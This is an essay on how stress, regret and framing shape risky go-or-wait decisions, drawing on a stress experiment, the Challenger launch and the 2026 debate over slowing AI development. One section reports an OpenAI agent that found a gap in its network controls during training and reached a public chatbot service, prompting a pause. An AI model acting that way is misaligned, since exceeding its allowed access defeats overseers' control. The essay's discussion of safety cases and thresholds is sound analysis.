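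People might also choose the option they expect to regret less. *Acute stress amplifies experienced and anticipated regret in counterfactual decision-making* (Wu, van Dijk and Li, 2020) tested whether stress strengthens this tendency. Thirty students in Shenzhen held a hand in ice water while being filmed, and another 30 used warm water. Fifteen minutes later, the students began 80 choices between two wheels of fortune. Each wheel had stated odds of winning or losing 70 or 210 points, which were worth real money. After each choice, students saw their own wheel's result and then the other wheel's.

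Stressed students reacted more strongly to the comparison with the other wheel. They also gave about 21% more weight to anticipated regret when choosing (p = 0.013), but stress did not change the weight they gave to average winnings or to risk.

The size of that effect is uncertain because the statistical model assumed that everyone in a group gave regret the same weight, which probably makes the p-value too small. The measure of regret is also ambiguous. For wheels with higher outcomes x₁ and x₂ and lower outcomes y₁ and y₂, it was:

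r = (y₁ − x₂) − (y₂ − x₁)

This rearranges to (x₁ + y₁) − (x₂ + y₂), the difference between the two wheels' total outcomes, ignoring the odds. A student who paid less attention to the odds would therefore get the same score as one who feared regret.

In the worked example, both explanations predict waiting. Going ahead and meeting disaster leaves a person 950 worse off than waiting would have, while waiting needlessly leaves them only 50 worse off. A person who ignores the odds and compares a loss of 1,000 with a loss of 50 would also wait. A dangerous rival could reverse this, because a person might most regret holding back while the rival caused the disaster.

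### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, had warned that cold weather could stop their rubber seals from working. The company advised against launching below 53 °F (12 °C), the lowest temperature at any earlier launch. NASA managers challenged the advice, Thiokol's managers withdrew it after a private discussion, and the shuttle launched at about 36 °F (2 °C).

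In *Groupthink Reconsidered*, Glen Whyte (1989) used prospect theory to explain fiascos of this kind. He argued that decision-makers see a choice between a certain loss and a gamble that might avoid it, that most of them prefer the gamble, and that group discussion then strengthens that preference. At NASA, the certain loss would have been another delay to a launch that had already been postponed several times.

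Whyte offered this as an alternative to groupthink, the theory that close-knit groups make bad decisions because their members suppress doubts to preserve unity. *Alive and well after 25 years* (Esser, 1998) reports that a 1990 review found that most studies of groupthink only partly supported it. Another explanation is therefore possible, but the review doesn't show that Whyte's is right.

People tend to be cautious about small chances of large losses, which is a difficulty for Whyte's account. If the managers had believed there was even a 5% chance of disaster, and had overweighted it as people usually do with small chances, the loss from another delay might not have tempted them to gamble. They may instead have thought the danger was negligible. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, reported that estimates of the chance of losing a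 shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. In the worked example, a 1 in 100,000 chance would make going ahead look better than waiting, however waiting was described, even if that chance was heavily overweighted.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan reached a similar view after studying NASA's records. She argued that staff gradually came to see damaged seals as normal because earlier shuttles had returned safely with them. In her account, managers followed the rules as they understood them and did not think they were gambling.

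Other explanations also fit. NASA was Thiokol's customer, so Thiokol's managers may have been deferring to it. NASA had also accepted several delays in the preceding days, though it could have seen each of those as a loss too. A theory of fiascos needs to explain those decisions as well, and studying only the launches that ended badly leaves them out. No one measured the managers' stress that night, so the case can't show whether stress contributed to the decision.

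### Two descriptions of slowing down AI

In the debate over how fast companies should develop AI, some people describe slowing down as losing a race, and others describe speed as risking catastrophe. In Paris in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance said that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". That October, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be developed safely and the public supports developing it. The statement listed "potential human extinction" among its concerns.

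The same two descriptions were common in September 2026. *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said AI companies might need to slow down as monitoring became less reliable. Days later, President Donald Trump said the US was ahead of China and that he wanted to "keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins", according to *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026). Trump treated the lead as something the country already had, so slowing down would mean losing it.

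But besides wording, the two sides dispute how likely a catastrophe is and whether a rival would overtake anyone who slowed down. Trump also said that critics were "bringing up things that won't happen". Someone who believes that has reason to go ahead however anyone describes the choice. Garekar notes in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026) that Trump and his allies dismiss the warnings as overblown or self-serving, while the AI leaders who give them want a coordinated slowdown.

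OpenAI made a real choice between going ahead and waiting that month. On September 20, during a training run, an AI agent that was supposed to use only a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network controls and reached a public chatbot service. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the company stopped that run and later paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as any use of those models with tools. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) puts the suspension at 11 days, ending on October 1. That count seems to start on the day of the incident, so the wider pause was probably shorter.

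Meanwhile, Trump was telling reporters that the US would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

On November 30, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman used both descriptions in one company document, *People must remain in control of the future*. They called keeping people in control "both the reason to keep building AI and the reason to place limits" on superintelligence. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes them as saying they would "rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders humanity's control". They also wrote that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost".

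They propose that all the leading companies accept shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Such an agreement would change the outcomes, because if rivals also had to wait, each company would lose less by waiting and would have less reason to fear that a careless competitor would go first. But as Constantin points out, the proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Without those details, a company that waits can't be confident that its rivals will wait too.

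No study has measured stress or cortisol in the people who make these decisions, so nobody knows whether stress has influenced them. Acute stress lasts an hour or two at most, while companies and governments argue over AI policy for months. If acute stress matters, it is more likely to matter in the first hour after an incident, when someone has to decide whether to shut a system down.

### Safeguards that don't depend on the direction

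Since the direction of any stress effect is uncertain, telling stressed decision-makers to be bolder or more cautious could make their decisions worse. Stating the choice as both gains and losses, setting thresholds beforehand, and delaying the decision could help whether stress increases or reduces risk taking.

Stating both frames takes the least effort. In the worked example, a briefing could say that waiting loses 50 and keeps 950, and that going ahead has a 95% chance of losing nothing and a 5% chance of losing everything. Gangemi and colleagues note that similar changes to the disease problem have removed or reversed the framing effect. But the wording still slightly influenced Mayiwar's professionals, who answered both versions, so putting both frames in one description may work better than presenting them one after the other.

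Nobody has tested this precaution on stressed people. It also can't correct a distorted view of the odds, because someone who treats a 5% chance as 11% waits under both descriptions. It can't settle a dispute about the facts either. Even if NASA's managers had seen the launch described both ways, they might still have believed the danger was tiny.

Setting thresholds beforehand lets people decide in calm conditions what would justify going ahead or stopping. They then have less to work out under time pressure, which is when stress seemed to do the most harm in the packing experiment by Doroc and colleagues. A threshold also determines which side has to prove its case. Thiokol's engineers later said they had been put in the position of proving that the launch was unsafe. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed the reverse, that companies should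 have to document their safety arguments before continuing any training run of this kind on their most advanced models.

The September incident shows how a written assumption can serve as a threshold for stopping. In its safety argument, OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. When that proved false, the company had a specific reason to stop. Its condition for restarting was also fairly specific. Staff had to confirm that the gap was closed and try again to break through the controls. According to Condon, OpenAI also promised to resume only when "confident", a condition that is much easier to reinterpret under pressure.

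Thresholds fail if the people under pressure can set them aside. After finding serious damage to the shuttle's seals in 1985, NASA imposed a formal restriction on launches, then waived it for flight after flight, including Challenger's last. Keeping to a threshold can also be a mistake if it is set at the wrong level or based on the wrong measure. Changing one is safer if someone who isn't facing the deadline has to agree.

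Delaying a choice gives people time to look at both options and check the odds. Removing a one-second deadline weakened framing effects in several experiments, although that is very different from adding a day to a decision that has already taken a week. Delay also gives cortisol time to return to normal, which usually takes an hour or two. This is a weaker reason to wait, because experiments on timing have had conflicting results about whether people are bolder or more cautious soon after stress, so we can't conclude from them that later choices are better.

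A short delay may lead to only a small loss. If waiting a week loses 50, waiting an hour loses about 0.3 at the same rate. The danger is leaving a harmful process running while people calm down. OpenAI avoided that in September by stopping the affected run first and deciding on the wider pause afterwards. But stopping isn't always safe. A pilot on final approach or a surgeon halfway through an operation can't simply halt, so people in those jobs need to agree in advance on what to do while they think.
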